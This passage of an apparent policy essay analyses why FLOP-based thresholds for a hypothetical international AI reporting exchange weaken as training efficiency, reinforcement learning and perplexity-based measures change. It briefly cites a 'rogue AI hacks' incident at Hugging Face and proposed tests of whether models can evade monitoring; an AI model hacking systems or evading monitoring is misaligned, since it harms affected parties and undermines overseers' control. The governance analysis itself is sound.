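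At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP to train with 2019 methods would need about 2.3 × 10²⁴ with 2025 methods, which is below the hypothetical exchange's reporting threshold of 10²⁵. This estimate is rough at best, because the experiments used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and large models may have improved at a different rate.

McCandlish's disclosure is more direct evidence because it concerns frontier models. Some of the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP advanced what AI could do. In the hypothetical exchange, home countries question developers only about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, so nobody would have asked about these models.

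California's AI safety law uses the same threshold and has a similar problem. IT之家 reports that McCandlish blamed reliance on this threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident unregulated. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that the law did not apply to the incident. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

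The LessWrong user backslashN concludes that the news is very bad for agreements that depend on verifying compute, because clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Nesov replies that "most" does not rule out the largest Claude models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the best one took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a copycat would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. The correction is fair, but another threefold improvement would lower the requirement to about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

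### Computing that happens after the main run

Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many models also use more computation on each answer by working through the problem at length before replying.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of AI capability around the time developers adopted these techniques. Models that reason before answering improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress in other areas may have been slower.

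Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned early on that laws on advanced AI largely assume that more pretraining is the route to more capable models. That warning still applies, but the signs he cited that pretraining was reaching its limits have held up poorly, since OpenAI's pretraining results have improved quickly in 2026.

An exchange could count reinforcement learning towards the total, and according to backslashN, Anthropic's figure does include it. But providers may have trouble recognising it, because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which can look much like answering customers. The invented exchange's floor applies only to training, so a provider that mistook reinforcement learning for answering customers would leave out part of the run.

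If the members also counted the computing used to run finished models, that unit would change in value too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

### The dispute over perplexity

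In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki proposes that developers instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki acknowledges that the published figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, where lower is better. The tester gives the model the start of a text and looks up the probability the model assigned to the word, or part of a word, that comes next. The tester repeats this through the text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. If a model gave two correct words probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, its loss would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

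OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next word therefore rose by 2 percent a year in the first period and 17 percent a year in the second. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range for the acceleration as four to ten times.

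The cause of the change is less clear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once, so the recent pace may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact.

Broader measures of capability did not speed up as much. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use long outputs, which perplexity does not capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

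Raschka also wishes that OpenAI had plotted its results against training FLOP. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. The faster fall in loss is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's disclosure that a FLOP now achieves more.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes that AI companies will agree on common limits based on such measurements. As Kaplan describes the plan, each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that pretraining loss ignores reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures behind the objection. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests:

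| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which is harder to make safe. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also worries companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

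These are strong arguments against using pretraining loss alone, but Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

Perplexity would not suit an exchange based on providers' reports. A provider can count chips and hours, but only the developer can measure the loss from which perplexity is calculated, so governments would again have to rely on what developers say about themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic also each measure loss on their own data, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Kaplan would combine a capability score, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, and would have outside auditors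 work inside the companies to check the results. Those results could supplement the providers' records.

### How far the threshold can fall

Members could also keep counting FLOP and change the threshold regularly. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel do this, lowering the threshold when a new model matches an older one's test results with less compute. They point out that the European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold without a full vote in Parliament.

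Lowering the threshold would work for some years, but it would bring in more and more companies. If efficiency kept improving 1.9-fold a year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in five years to cover equally capable models. About 34 H100 chips could perform that much computation in a year, compared with 800 for the original threshold, so officials would have far more records to check.

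The members could instead keep the threshold high and monitor only the largest runs, which will probably still produce the most capable models. But abilities the members once considered dangerous would then become available to developers who never appear in the records.

### Which difference does the most damage

The comparison with tax fails most seriously because governments have little interest in supervising their own developers. The hypothetical exchange depends on the home country's government being willing to question the developer. Other members can punish a country that withholds records, but they can hardly force its officials to ask difficult questions.

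The changing value of a FLOP is the second most serious problem. It would weaken the exchange even if every government wanted it to succeed, and it would get worse every year. It ranks lower because the members can still do something about it. For now, a floor of 10²⁵ FLOP covers few enough companies that officials can examine each one.

Rivalry between countries ranks third because it limits which countries join more than how well the exchange works among those that do. If the United States took part, an exchange among allies could cover most of the world's AI chips. China has about a tenth of them, but its absence is more serious than that share suggests because some of the leading developers are based there.

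The lack of a remedy ranks last among the differences from tax, although it is the main reason to worry about dangerous models. It ranks last because faster reports would remove most of the delay, and the remaining problem affects national reporting rules as much as an international exchange.

A serious accident could change this order. Governments might then fear their own developers' models more than they fear losing business, and rivalry between countries could become a bigger obstacle than reluctance at home.
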